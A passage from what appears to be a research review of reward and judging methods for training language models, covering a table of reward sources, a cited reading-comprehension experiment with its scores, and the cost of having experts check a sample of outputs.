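| Judge mixed with rules | Real outputs, and rules for some of them | Only through the judge's part |
| CER | A reference answer to every question | No |
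| Weighted reference solutions | A checker and a solution for every problem | No |

Rentschler and Roberts present one experiment as a step beyond checkable tasks. They trained the policy on 1,600 reading questions, each with a correct answer, and also asked the judge whether the text supported each of the policy's answers, even if the answer seemed factually wrong. On a separate test in which the text contradicts common knowledge, the policy scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for training with correct answers alone. On the kinds of questions it had trained on, its average fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, and on DROP, one of the eight sources, its score fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. The experiment shows that self-judging can add a goal that the correct answers don't cover, but it doesn't show that self-judging works without them.

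A judge that commits to its own answer before grading, as in Zhou's experiments, doesn't need an answer key, but it can't help with questions it can't solve.

For open-ended work, the most promising idea may be to have experts check a random sample. Checking 1% of 50,000 questions would take 500 expert assessments, which is affordable in many fields. A reference answer written by an expert often wouldn't be enough, because a very different essay or treatment plan could be just as good. The experts would have to grade the policy's own answers, which change throughout training, so they couldn't do all the grading in advance. They would also need to notice when a persuasive answer is wrong, which is the same problem the judge has.
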